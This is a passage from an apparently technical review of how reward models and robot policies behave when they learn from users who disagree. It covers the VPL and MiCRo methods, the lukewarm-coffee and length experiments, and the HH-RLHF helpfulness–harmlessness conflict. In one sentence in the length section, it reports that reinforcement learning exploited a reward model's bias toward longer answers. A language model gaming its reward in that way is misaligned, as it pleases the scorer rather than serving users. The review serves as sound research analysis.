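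The researchers also trained policies on learned rewards in LunarLander, a simple simulation of a spacecraft landing on the Moon. All those rewards came from fits with two reward functions. Choosing questions for information gain led to better policies than choosing them at random. To score the policies, the researchers matched each one to a user using the users' true rewards, which nobody would know outside a simulation.

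### People who ranked the recordings

The LunarLander user study had 24 participants, and the Fetch user study had 26, in 13 pairs. Both took place online during the pandemic, so the Fetch participants watched videos of the robot.

In LunarLander, the researchers created the disagreement themselves. Before each ranking, a participant read an instruction either to land softly (60% chance) or to stay in the air as long as possible (40% chance). The algorithm had no access to the instruction. Each participant thus represented two users with nearly opposite goals.

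The Fetch study came closer to real disagreement. Its instruction page, *Banana Experiment*, from the researchers' laboratory, Stanford ILIAD, described the three shelves and reminded participants that there were no right answers. Participants chose a preferred shelf and a least reasonable one, kept these choices from their teammate, and had to stick to them throughout. They could also decide whether to rank failed attempts high or low. However, the page told them only that their teammate's preferences might be different. If people had picked their favourite shelves at random, about four of the thirteen pairs would have chosen the same one.

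Each pair answered 40 questions, with one member answering about 60% of them. The information-gain method chose fifteen questions, another fifteen were random, and the last ten were a test. The study's stated hypotheses were only about how to choose questions, and both methods fitted two reward functions. Information gain matched the final accuracy of random questions with about 35% fewer rankings in LunarLander and about 10% fewer with the Fetch robot.

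The comparison with a single reward is in an appendix. Both fits used the fifteen random questions, and the researchers measured the log-likelihood of the ten test rankings, which is the logarithm of the probability each fit gave to people's actual answers. Higher (less negative) scores are better. The last row gives the score for treating all 720 orders as equally likely, assuming natural logarithms.

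| Study | Single-reward baseline | Two reward functions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, 24 people | −8.23 | −5.91 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fetch, 13 pairs | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |
| Random guessing | −6.58 | −6.58 | |

The LunarLander difference is far too large to be due to chance. The Fetch result, which the banana example relies on, is weaker. The difference is in the same direction, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance with 13 pairs, and the pairs who agreed would have made it smaller.

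Even the LunarLander result is hard to interpret, because the baseline did worse than random guessing. The baseline adds up the features of the top-ranked movement from each question and rescales the total to a fixed length. It doesn't use the order of the other five movements, or even which movements they were. The fixed length also prevents it from adjusting to how consistently people choose. In the Fetch study, the features appear to run from 0 to 1, so adding them up can never produce a negative weight. The baseline there also cannot score the lowest speed above the highest, even if both users prefer the lowest.

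A proper single fit would have used the same Plackett-Luce model with one set of weights. On its training data, it can always match random guessing by setting all weights to zero. With two nearly opposite instructions, it might well have ended up close to random guessing. If it had scored −6.58 on the test rankings, the gap in LunarLander would have been 0.67 instead of 2.32. Two reward functions would probably still have predicted better, but much of the published difference may come from the crude baseline.

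All these results are about predicting rankings. Myers and colleagues never trained a robot on the pooled reward, in simulation or on the Fetch, so they argued for the failure in their introduction without observing it. They explain that training a policy on the real Fetch would have been infeasible and unsafe. A simpler test would have been to fit one reward to each pair's rankings, find the highest-scoring of the 351 recordings, and ask both members of the pair to rate it. Among pairs who had named different favourite shelves, this would have shown how often the top recording used one person's favourite and how often it used a shelf neither wanted.

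### Later work on robots and conflicting users

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* describes an experiment in which three non-disabled users tried different gaits in Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton for the legs. The gaits varied in step length, step duration and two angles of the pelvis. The researchers fitted a separate reward for each person, and the learned rewards agreed in some respects and differed in others. The experiment shows that real users disagree, but it doesn't show what a single reward fitted to all three would have learned from their disagreement.

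More recent studies each supply part of the missing test. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes earlier work on adapting robots to people as mostly limited to single users, with conflicts between users left unaddressed. It proposes to resolve such conflicts by gradual argumentation, a family of methods that make the conflict explicit and calculate how strong each argument is from the arguments that support or attack it.

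In *CRED* (2026), real people compared robot movements in tabletop and navigation tasks, and the researchers then ran the learned rewards on physical robots. But the instructions defined one correct reward for all participants. For example, the researchers told them that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so. They scored each learned reward by how closely it matched the correct one, so a participant who cared less about energy would have lowered the score.

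*Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) uses scripts to simulate users who disagree. In one of its tasks, a robot must carry an object past a wall that has a low gap and a high gap. User A wants it to use the low gap, and users B and C want the high one. The users also disagree about where to put the object down, and C wants the robot to move slowly. Each script steps in when the robot heads for the wrong gap or breaks another of that user's rules. The robot learns from these corrections and not from comparisons, so a policy that averaged the users' steering, as in imitation learning, could head for the wall between the gaps.

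*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a shared policy and several separate ones. In the United States, medical exoskeletons for the legs need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and a company can hardly certify a separate policy for every customer. So the paper's method divides users into a small number of groups, with the number chosen by the company, and learns one reward and one policy for each group.

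Each user labels a few short movements as good or bad. The algorithm assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains their labels, refits each group's reward, and repeats. Users outside a group still slightly influence its reward, to keep the rewards of very small groups from overfitting. Unlike the banana study, this method requires knowing which labels came from the same person.

Good-or-bad labels also change what a single reward would learn. In the model, the chance of a "good" label is the logistic function of the movement's score, so a flexible pooled reward ranks movements by their share of "good" labels. A movement that everyone finds acceptable ranks above one that half the users love and the other half reject. If both users labeled the middle shelf bad, it would rank last.

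Kim and colleagues report that their grouped policies did better than an existing shared-policy method on all three of their measures of social welfare, and also better than a separate policy for each user when feedback was sparse and noisy. The first result supports the view that a single policy can serve a divided population worse than a handful of policies. The second shows that when each person has given only a few labels, labels from others who want roughly the same thing help to fill the gaps. Both results come from four simulated walking and running bodies with artificially added noise, not real robots.

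## Simulated robots and language models trained on pooled users

Unlike Myers and colleagues, Poddar and colleagues trained a robot on a pooled reward, in four simulated tasks. Their study shows where a policy goes when it maximises one reward fitted to users who disagree. Each of the three outcomes that people call averaging appears in at least one task.

The users are programs that compare pairs of states, such as two positions of the robot, each using its own reward function. The researchers pool these comparisons and fit a Bradley-Terry reward with a small neural network that can represent several peaks. In the maze and table-top tasks, they then train a policy by offline reinforcement learning. The fitted reward scores every step in a fixed set of recorded movements, and the policy learns which recorded actions lead to high scores without trying any of its own. In each test the robot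 serves one user, and it succeeds if it does what that user's reward function favors.

If two equally common users want a robot to go to different places, a robot that always goes to the same place succeeds half the time, and no robot can do better without information about the user. So only a success rate clearly below 50% on this test would be evidence against the pooled reward.

### Where the pooled policies went

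In the maze, a point-sized robot starts at a random place, and two users want it to go to different goals. Given two positions, each user picks the one with the shorter path to her own goal. Poddar and colleagues report that the pooled policy converges to a wrong goal that suits neither user. They don't say where it is, but they describe their plot of the pooled reward as an average of the two users' peaks, so it is probably somewhere between the two goals. Judging by their descriptions, this is the only one of the four tasks in which the robot did worse than it would have by serving only one user.

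The Borda count explains how a compromise can win here. If a user always prefers the position nearer her goal, a position's rank depends on how many others are nearer to it. On an open floor, that number grows with the square of the position's distance from the goal. A position's pooled win rate therefore falls with its average squared distance from the two goals, which is smallest halfway between them. If the goals are two metres apart in the centre of a room six metres square, and the comparisons cover the floor evenly, the halfway point wins 91% of its comparisons and each goal wins only 83%. In a single straight corridor with closely spaced positions, the number of nearer positions grows at most in proportion to distance, and the halfway point at best ties with the goals. A maze with many junctions falls between the open floor and the corridor.

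The failure also depends on a mismatch between the comparisons and the test. In the comparisons, each user ranks stopping halfway above reaching the other user's goal, but the test counts both outcomes as failures.

The paper's appendix contains a simpler example, with four annotators whose favourites lie along a line. The exponential of each annotator's reward is a bell curve, so the reward falls with the squared distance from her favourite. The noisy users in the hand calculation had rewards of this kind, and their pooled reward peaked in the middle. Poddar and colleagues found that the pooled reward averaged the different peaks, as the hand calculation would suggest.

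With ten goals in the maze instead of two, a pooled baseline settled on a single user's goal. This may still have been a compromise, because one of ten goals could easily lie near the middle of the maze, where a compromise would also be.

In the table-top task, a robot arm has to put a box at one of two spots. The pooled policy picks a spot at random, as it would if the reward scored both equally. Equal scores are likely because each user's reward function gives 1 point to a box released at her spot and at most 0.05 to any other state. If these users choose noisily, they closely resemble the users in the hand calculation who value only their favourites, and whose pooled reward has two equal peaks. But a compromise would have been hard to learn whatever the reward, because a planning program produced the recordings by carrying the box to one of the two spots at random, so the policy had few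 examples of putting it down anywhere else.

In the bowl task, a mobile robot has to leave a bowl in one of five places in a home, such as the desk or the sofa. Five simulated users each rank the places in a random order, and the robot picks the place with the highest score. The appendix plots the rewards for one set of users, most of whom rank the desk first. The pooled reward also ranks the desk first, so the robot leaves the bowl there, which satisfies only the users who want the desk.

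A majority doesn't guarantee this outcome, because a place that nearly everyone ranks high can have a higher Borda count than the majority's favourite. Poddar and colleagues also ran the task with 100 users. If those rankings were random too, each place would be the favourite of about 20 users, so even the best fixed choice would be wrong for about three users in four.

In the tidying task, the robot puts kitchen objects away for users who sort them either by material, such as metal or plastic, or by function, such as cooking or eating. The pooled reward was correct for objects the users agreed on and matched one kind of user on the rest. If the users agreed on three objects out of five and split evenly on the other two, the robot would be right 80% of the time, averaged across users, but it would put both contested objects in the wrong place for half of them.

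### Inferring the user from a few choices

The paper's remedy, variational preference learning (VPL), gives the reward function a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that represents whatever makes one user's reward differ from another's. The developers don't specify what the numbers mean or how many kinds of user there are. They only need to know which choices came from the same person.

A neural network called the encoder reads several comparisons by one user, including which option she chose each time. It outputs a bell-shaped distribution over z, which should be narrow if the choices leave little doubt about the user and wide if they reveal little. The algorithm draws a z from this distribution and passes it to the reward network along with each option, so the score becomes r(option, z). The Bradley-Terry formula then turns score differences into predicted choices as usual. Training adjusts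 both networks together to maximise

average over users of [ log P(her choices, given z) − β × KL(q(z, given her choices) ‖ p(z)) ]

q is the encoder's distribution for this user, and p is the prior, a bell-shaped distribution shared by all users. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p, and β weights this penalty. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the choices summed over every possible z, but that sum is too hard to compute. With β at 1, the expression above is a lower bound on the logarithm of that sum.

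The penalty also helps with training the policy. The algorithm draws values of z from the prior, scores recorded movements with r(state, z), and trains one policy that takes z as an input. This policy works for a new user only if her z resembles the values it was trained on. She compares a few pairs of states, the encoder infers her z, and the robot acts on it.

Training one policy for many users also requires rewards on a common scale. Bradley-Terry scores don't provide one, because only the differences between them matter, and those differences can grow without limit when a user always chooses consistently. Some values of z can therefore produce much larger scores than others, and the users with the largest scores can dominate training. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the state beats a sample of 1,000 other states, given z. This average is again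 the Borda count, computed for one user at a time, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

In the maze, the rescaled version did better than raw scores and two simpler ways of rescaling. One of these, dividing by the average score, did very badly. VPL reached the right goal about as often as a policy that was told the user's true reward, and it beat the pooled baselines in all four tasks. In the table-top, bowl and tidying tasks, the pooled policies already did about as well as a robot could without knowing the user, so the improvement mainly shows how much that knowledge helps.

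The number of questions mattered in the tidying task because objects that everyone sorts the same way reveal nothing about the user. The researchers had the algorithm choose the questions that would provide the most information about z. In their control experiments, it needed half as many answers to perform as well as it did with random questions.

### Two pet lovers and a filtered dataset

The language experiments test how well a reward model predicts choices, without training a policy. For the Pets dataset, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Two simulated users both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers the reverse, so they disagree about only one of the six possible pairs of animals.

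The second dataset, UltraFeedback-P, uses the public UltraFeedback collection, in which GPT-4 scored answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Each simulated user is assigned one of these qualities and picks the answer that scores higher on it. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| Test set | Single reward | VPL |
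|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The 95% on the full Pets set hides the disagreement. If the six pairs of animals are equally common, a model that is always right on five of them and right 63% of the time on the sixth scores 94% overall. A developer who saw only the overall score might conclude that a single reward was almost good enough, although it does little better than guessing when users disagree.

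Poddar and colleagues explain that a single reward model can score above 50% by matching the larger group's preferences, because the datasets are imbalanced. Distributional preference learning, a baseline that predicts a spread of scores without knowing the user, reached 71% on the same contested pairs. Always matching the larger group should have scored at least that well, unless the sentences themselves happened to reveal who the user was. The ordinary reward model scored lower, so it may not have consistently matched the larger group.

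The 49.8% on two-user UltraFeedback-P has a simpler explanation in how the data was filtered. One user wants helpful answers and the other wants honest ones, and the researchers removed every pair on which they agreed or were undecided, leaving about 4,000 of the original 64,000 pairs. On each remaining pair, a single reward is right for one user and wrong for the other, whichever answer it prefers. If the test includes both users' choices equally, any single reward must score 50%, however well it was trained. The filtering made sense for testing whether VPL could tell the users apart, but the result doesn't show how often a single reward would fail on ordinary data.

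VPL's 74.8% is close to the 77% that both VPL and the single reward scored when all the choices came from one user, who cared only about honesty. That test used data from the four-user set, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that VPL achieved most of the improvement possible from knowing the user. With the larger Llama-2 model, the single reward scored 47% and VPL 76%, each in one training run. The four-user set keeps pairs on which some of the users agree, so a single reward can do slightly better than chance.

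The simulated users were also unusually easy to identify. Each answered eight questions from a fixed list of 100, or 16 in the Llama-2 experiment. In the two-user version, the users disagreed about every question on the list, so one correctly recorded answer was enough to identify the user. The encoder only had to learn which answers belonged to which user.

This helps explain why VPL tolerates noise. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the answers at test time, VPL still beat the baselines. Even a simple vote among eight such answers would identify the user about 93% of the time. When they flipped half, the answers carried no information and VPL did no better than the single reward.

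Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulated users because no large, realistic dataset of divergent preferences existed. They also hope to replace the fixed survey with preferences that users express in ordinary conversation. In the UltraFeedback-P experiments, they set β to zero, so the penalty on z had no effect, which matters for later work.

### When the hidden variable goes unused

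*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL can revert to a single reward during training. The encoder gives every user nearly the same distribution over z, and the reward network learns to ignore z. This problem, called posterior collapse, was already known from other models with hidden variables.

Kim and Kim suggest two causes. Users' choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress into a list of numbers, so z is unreliable early in training. The reward network also sees the full question and answer, so it can predict many choices without z. Once the reward network ignores z, the encoder can reduce the KL penalty to zero by outputting the prior for every user.

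They test for collapse by counting how many of the numbers in z vary noticeably between users. They also reverse all of a user's choices and feed them back to the encoder. The average z becomes roughly the opposite if the encoder works, but stays the same if it has collapsed.

With four types of user, none of the numbers in z varied in any of the six combinations of two Llama models and three values of β. VPL's accuracy was about 57%, the same as the single reward's. With two types, VPL collapsed in both models at the smallest β. This is surprising if the penalty is the main cause of collapse, because a smaller β weakens the penalty.

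Avoiding collapse did not make z useful, either. In some two-user runs, about 90% of the numbers in z varied between users, but VPL's accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the single reward model's.

These results also show how much the original filtering mattered. Kim and Kim's two-user set contains about 28,000 training samples for each type of user, and a single reward scores about 62% on it. If two equally common users disagreed on every pair, a single reward would score 50%. The users must therefore agree on at least roughly a quarter of the pairs, and on more if the reward makes mistakes on those pairs. Including them raises a single reward's score. It may also make it harder for the encoder to tell users apart, because a survey question that everyone answers the same way doesn't help identify who is answering.

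Kim and Kim propose three changes to VPL. The first adds a loss that trains the encoder to give each user and her mirror image opposite average values of z. The second allows more complicated distributions over z, and the third adjusts how strongly z affects the reward. With the larger Llama model, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 62.2% with four user types, but only from 62.7% to 63.7% with two. Removing the mirror-image loss lowered accuracy by three points with the smaller model but hardly at all with the larger one, so its contribution is uncertain.

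### VPL with real users

Two other papers compare VPL with a single reward model on choices made by real people. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It keeps users with at least five comparisons, questions that seemed to leave room for personal taste, and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Chatbot Arena, human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and two datasets with simulated users.

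The table shows both papers' results alongside Kim and Kim's. The figures from Kim and Kim and from Ryan and colleagues are for Llama-3.1-8B, and those from Xu and colleagues are for users who appeared in the training data.

| Study and data | Users | Single reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim, UltraFeedback-P, two types | simulated | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Kim and Kim, UltraFeedback-P, four types | simulated | 57.4% | 57.1% |
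| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | real | 68.3% | 54.9% |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | real | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, PersonalLLM | simulated | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | simulated | 63.0% | 59.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, Reddit summaries | real | 63.2% | 57.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | real | 80.3% | 64.9% |

VPL never clearly beats the single reward in this table, and it does much worse with all the real users. But the comparisons with real users give the single reward an advantage. Ryan and colleagues trained their single reward on the unfiltered datasets, which include many users and choices that their benchmark leaves out. Xu and colleagues ran VPL on GPT-2, as its published code does, while their single reward used features from a much stronger model. Some of the gap on Chatbot Arena must come from that difference, but the table doesn't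 show how much.

Xu and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by testing existing personalised methods with the same features and labelled choices as the single reward. The two strongest, LoRe and MRM, beat the single reward by 2 and 7 points on the Reddit summaries when each user in the training data supplied 100 labelled examples, so knowing the user can help with real people too. On Chatbot Arena, where each user in the training data supplied only 25 labelled pairs, neither method gained more than 1 point. Those users may mostly agree, or 25 choices may be too few to show how they differ.

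## Short answers or long ones: raters with opposite tastes in text

People often explain averaging using length. Some raters want short answers, others want long ones, and the trained model supposedly writes medium answers that please neither group. Length is a good test of this because it has a real middle, so raters can compare a medium answer with a short or long one, and because researchers can count the words a trained model writes. Experiments with simulated raters have produced something close to the expected result, but training on real people's choices has more often made answers longer.

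### Lukewarm coffee

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, treat reward fitting as a way to estimate a probability distribution. They suppose that each annotator has an implicit preference distribution, p*, which gives high probability to the outputs she likes. She picks A over B with probability

p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B))

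This is the Bradley-Terry formula with p* in place of exp(r), so with enough data and a flexible function, the fitted exp(r) is proportional to p*. In principle, a system could skip the second training step and produce each output with probability p*.

The researchers tested this with a simulated annotator that favored two regions of a scale from −10 to 10. Its distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5, with 40% of the probability, and a wider one at 2.5, with 60%. A small network fitted to 32,768 of its comparisons recovered both peaks.

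Dumoulin and colleagues then split these tastes between two annotators. One loves iced coffee (−2.5) and makes 40% of the choices, while the other loves hot coffee (2.5) and makes 60%. The model fitted to their pooled choices missed both peaks. They conclude that it learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys.

The table shows why the two cases differ. The percentages follow from the annotators' formulas, with lukewarm coffee at 0.

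| Choice | One person who likes both | Two people, pooled | Two people, pooled, each indifferent between coffees she dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot over lukewarm | 96% | 57% | 77% |
| Iced over lukewarm | 98% | 40% | 70% |

A person who likes both hot and iced coffee nearly always rejects lukewarm. In the pooled data, however, lukewarm gets votes from whichever annotator dislikes the alternative more. The iced-coffee drinker gives both hot and lukewarm coffee almost no probability, but she gives hot far less, and the formula depends only on the ratio, so she picks lukewarm over hot every time. If she were indifferent between two coffees she would never order, both extremes would beat lukewarm again, as in the last column. The lukewarm result therefore depends on how people choose between options they dislike, as it did in the hand calculation.

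By the Borda count, a flexible pooled reward should have one broad peak on the warm side of lukewarm. If the comparisons cover the scale evenly, coffee at −2.5 wins 69% of its comparisons, coffee at 0 wins 76%, and coffee at 2.5 wins 75%. The highest win rate, 78%, is at about 1.3. The hot-coffee drinker barely distinguishes between coffees close to her favourite, so a slightly cooler cup loses few of her votes and gains some from the other annotator.

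### Short and long sentences

Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), one on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and one on all sentences under 50 tokens. The first two served as annotators, and the third was the model to adapt.

A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each token, so long sentences almost always get lower probabilities. If this probability were the score, even the annotator trained on long sentences would pick a short sentence over a long one 97% of the time. The researchers therefore used the average log probability per token as the score. The table gives the resulting choice rates, where medium sentences have 21 to 29 tokens. The last column is the average of the two annotators' rates.

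| Choice | Annotator who likes short | Annotator who likes long | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| Short over long | 100% | 5% | 53% |
| Medium over long | 98% | 16% | 57% |

After training on the pooled choices, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. When the researchers instead simulated one annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the trained model's sentence lengths had two separate peaks.

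Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the popular claim, but the comparison is weak evidence. The two annotators rarely wrote medium sentences because they had never seen one in training. The model being adapted had seen all lengths and presumably wrote medium sentences from the start. The run with one annotator shows that, with the right choices, training can remove medium sentences. Training on the pooled choices did not remove them, but it may not have added any either. A reward that barely depended on length could have had the same effect.

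The choice rates also suggest that raters as a group are closer to indifferent about length than to preferring medium-length sentences. In the pooled data, short sentences narrowly beat both medium and long ones. These averages don't show the variation within each length class, and what the model writes also depends on how many plausible sentences there are at each length. Still, the figures give little reason to expect a reward that peaks at medium length.

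In the coffee example, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two annotators without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

### Sixty simulated raters

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that could have tested directly for a compromise. It had 60 programmed raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. A pooled reward that favoured medium length should therefore have suited the technical group best.

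Each rater compared answers to between 15 and 18 of the 20 prompts, for 971 comparisons in all. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to numerical summaries of the prompts and answers, and tested it on the quarter of the raters they had left out of training. They compared this pooled reward with a method that clusters the raters and fits a separate reward to each cluster.

| Group, as labelled in the paper | Pooled reward | Separate rewards |
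|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 (minority) | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 (majority) | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 (minority) | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All test choices | 46.9% | 67.9% |

All three groups had 20 raters, although Gopinadh and colleagues interpret the first column as a majority dominating two minorities. The overall accuracies in the table are consistent with 15 test raters divided 5, 6 and 4 between the groups. If so, the supposed majority had only 14 of the 45 training raters, fewer than either minority. Its higher accuracy must have another cause. Chance is plausible, because the gap between the best and worst groups is about two standard errors, which is not much for the extremes of three groups.

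The pooled reward's overall accuracy is also within one standard error of chance, given roughly 240 test comparisons. That could reflect conflict between the groups, but the regression had 768 inputs and only about 730 training comparisons, so it could easily have fitted random patterns in the data. The raters followed their group's taste only 80% to 85% of the time, so the setting was not "noise-free" as the researchers claim.

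The 21-point improvement from separate rewards is too large to be sampling error, but it relies on extra information, because the method needs some of a rater's choices to place her in a cluster. The study leaves open the question of medium answers, because Gopinadh and colleagues identify the groups only by number, report no preferred length for the pooled reward, and did not train a policy on it.

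### The error that remains with unlimited data

A theorem might seem to settle what small simulations cannot. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, set out to prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error when the choices come from a mixture of groups. They assume that each of K groups follows its own Bradley-Terry model, and that each makes up at least a share ρ of the raters for every prompt. Their bound is

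loss ≥ 2ρK × (average over prompts of the variance between the groups' mean choice rates) + H

where H is the loss of a predictor that knows which group made each choice, and that group's exact choice rates. The variance term is meant to be the price of using one reward for everybody.

As printed, the bound is weaker than it looks, because it reduces to loss ≥ H however much the groups disagree. Shen and colleagues average each group's choice rate over pairs of answers before taking the variance between groups, and they assume that both answers in a pair come independently from the same language model. Either answer is then equally likely to come first, so every group picks the first answer half the time on average, and the variance between groups is zero.

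Taking the variance separately for each pair fixes the argument. If 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B, H is zero because each group is perfectly predictable. By the corrected bound, the loss of a single reward is then at least 0.48, and the actual minimum is 0.67.

The result holds for any predictor that does not know the rater's group, not only for Bradley-Terry models. A mixture of two reward functions would also have to predict 60% for an unknown rater, with the same loss of 0.67. The error measures how much it would help to know who is choosing. It does not measure which answer the reward ranks first, so it cannot show that a compromise wins.

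The experiments are more informative about that, although their "groups" are rating criteria, not people. HelpSteer2 rates each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Shen and colleagues turned each criterion into a set of comparisons won by the higher-rated answer, then pooled the sets. The single reward model matched the verbosity ratings 88% of the time, more than any other criterion. It clearly scored wordier answers higher, which is unsurprising because the higher verbosity rating always counted as the win and no criterion rewarded brevity.

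The second dataset, RPR, does include a criterion for clarity and conciseness, along with eight others such as humour and scientific rigour. A single reward matched the choices for humour, storytelling and linguistic creativity 84% to 88% of the time, but only 47% for clarity and conciseness, 42% for factual accuracy and 33% for scientific rigour. The four creative criteria supplied about 3,300 training pairs before filtering, compared with 2,000 for clarity, accuracy and rigour, so the reward seems to have favoured the larger group.

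MiCRo fits several reward functions and a router that weights them according to the prompt and a description of what the user wants. It raised average accuracy from 66% to 82% on RPR, but only from 76% to 78% on HelpSteer2. Much of the RPR improvement depended on the training data. When Shen and colleagues trained on a large collection of general preference data instead, the single reward scored 80% on the RPR test and MiCRo 81%.

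### How reward models score disputed pairs

Length is the most common source of disagreement that researchers have identified among real raters. Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements they analysed in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. Earlier research had found that raters as a whole lean towards long answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often differ in how much detail they want.

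The disagreements are also often large. Wang, He and colleagues examined the individual ratings in the same two datasets in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). In MultiPref, raters took opposite sides on 46% of pairs, and their judgements fell into separate clusters on 37%. In HelpSteer2, 24% of answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Some of these gaps must be due to chance because each item had so few raters, but the pattern is more than slight variation around a shared opinion.

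Zhang and colleagues found that pooled reward models did not tend to give two answers closer scores when raters disagreed about them. They tested whether a small score difference could identify disputed pairs, using AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen other pair. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority votes reached 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and those trained on every individual label reached 0.44 and 0.49. Two large public reward models were also below 0.5 on MultiPref, at 0.49 and 0.40.

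When raters disagree about a pair of answers, these models usually favor one answer rather than score the two as nearly tied. The rating model trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels scored the two answers an average of 0.86 points apart when most raters called the pair a tie, but 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

This seems to conflict with *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which found that Bradley-Terry models trained on vote shares give smaller score differences than models trained on majority votes. The same result follows from the arithmetic for a single pair, but smaller differences overall don't necessarily show which pairs are disputed. In Zhang and colleagues' MultiPref experiment, switching from majority votes to all labels lowered the average predicted chance for the higher-scoring answer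 from 79% to 67%, even on pairs where raters agreed, so the model became less confident in general without learning where people disagree.

A single Bradley-Terry reward can represent an even split between raters by predicting a 50% chance for each answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that a small ensemble of reward models matches vote shares better than the best possible single deterministic model, but that deterministic model always gives the majority's answer a 100% chance. Its squared error on an evenly split pair is therefore 0.25. This limit applies to models that must pick a winner, not to all single reward functions.

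In practice, networks may have trouble predicting from the text alone whether an answer will divide people. Wang and colleagues trained a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, and it detected some of the disagreement, but far from reliably. The distribution had separate clusters for 63% of the answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those on which raters differed by at most one point.

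In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), one large reward model's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.25 over 500 pairs, but only 0.11 over the 325 most disputed. Some decline is inevitable, since average human scores probably vary less when raters cancel each other out. The low correlation shows that the model agrees poorly with the average person, but it doesn't show that the model favors the middle.

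### Do real chatbots settle on medium length?

No study appears to have shown that disagreement among real raters made a trained chatbot settle on medium-length answers. The closest evidence mostly points to longer answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes language models trained with three reward models. The reward model fitted to English data produced a language model whose answers were much longer than those in the reward model's training data. The researchers suspect that this data favoured longer answers and that reinforcement learning exploited the bias. The reward model fitted to multilingual data shortened answers slightly, and the baseline reward model lengthened them moderately.

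A modest lean in the data can have this effect if the reward keeps rising with length. Training can then push the policy to write longer answers than any the raters compared, just as the linear reward in the mini-golf experiment always favoured an extreme shot. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning consistently produced longer answers in earlier work, and that both human and model judges tend to favour them. These findings fit a majority effect better than a compromise, although none of these studies separated the raters by taste.

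Even if a chatbot did write medium-length answers, that would not prove the claim, because such answers could be most users' first choice. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, human annotators tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. The tendency was weak, but it is what one would expect if many people like answers of moderate length.

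To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which rater made each choice and each rater's preferred answer length. They could then train one policy on everyone's choices and a separate policy on each camp's choices, all starting from the same model. The popular claim would hold if the pooled policy wrote more medium-length answers than the starting model did, and if both camps ranked those answers below their own favourites.

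## Helpful or harmless: one reward model for two instructions

Raters with identical tastes can still make opposite choices if developers ask them different questions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a public dataset that many later studies use. Crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness in one part of the data and for harmlessness in the other. If someone asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, the same crowdworker would choose step-by-step instructions when judging helpfulness and a refusal when judging harmlessness.

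The helpfulness and harmlessness data often conflict. Reward models that Anthropic trained mainly on one quality did "much worse than chance" at judging the other, whereas a model that had learned nothing about the other quality would have been right about half the time. If developers train one reward model on both parts, the combined data look as if they came from two users who want opposite things.

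### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat both situations as one problem. They write the value of an option as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context, which includes anything the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity, the instruction she followed or a lapse of attention. For each z, the rater picks the option with the higher value, or picks either with equal probability if the values are equal. The share of choices that favor a over b is therefore the share of hidden contexts in which a has the higher value, plus half the share in which they tie.

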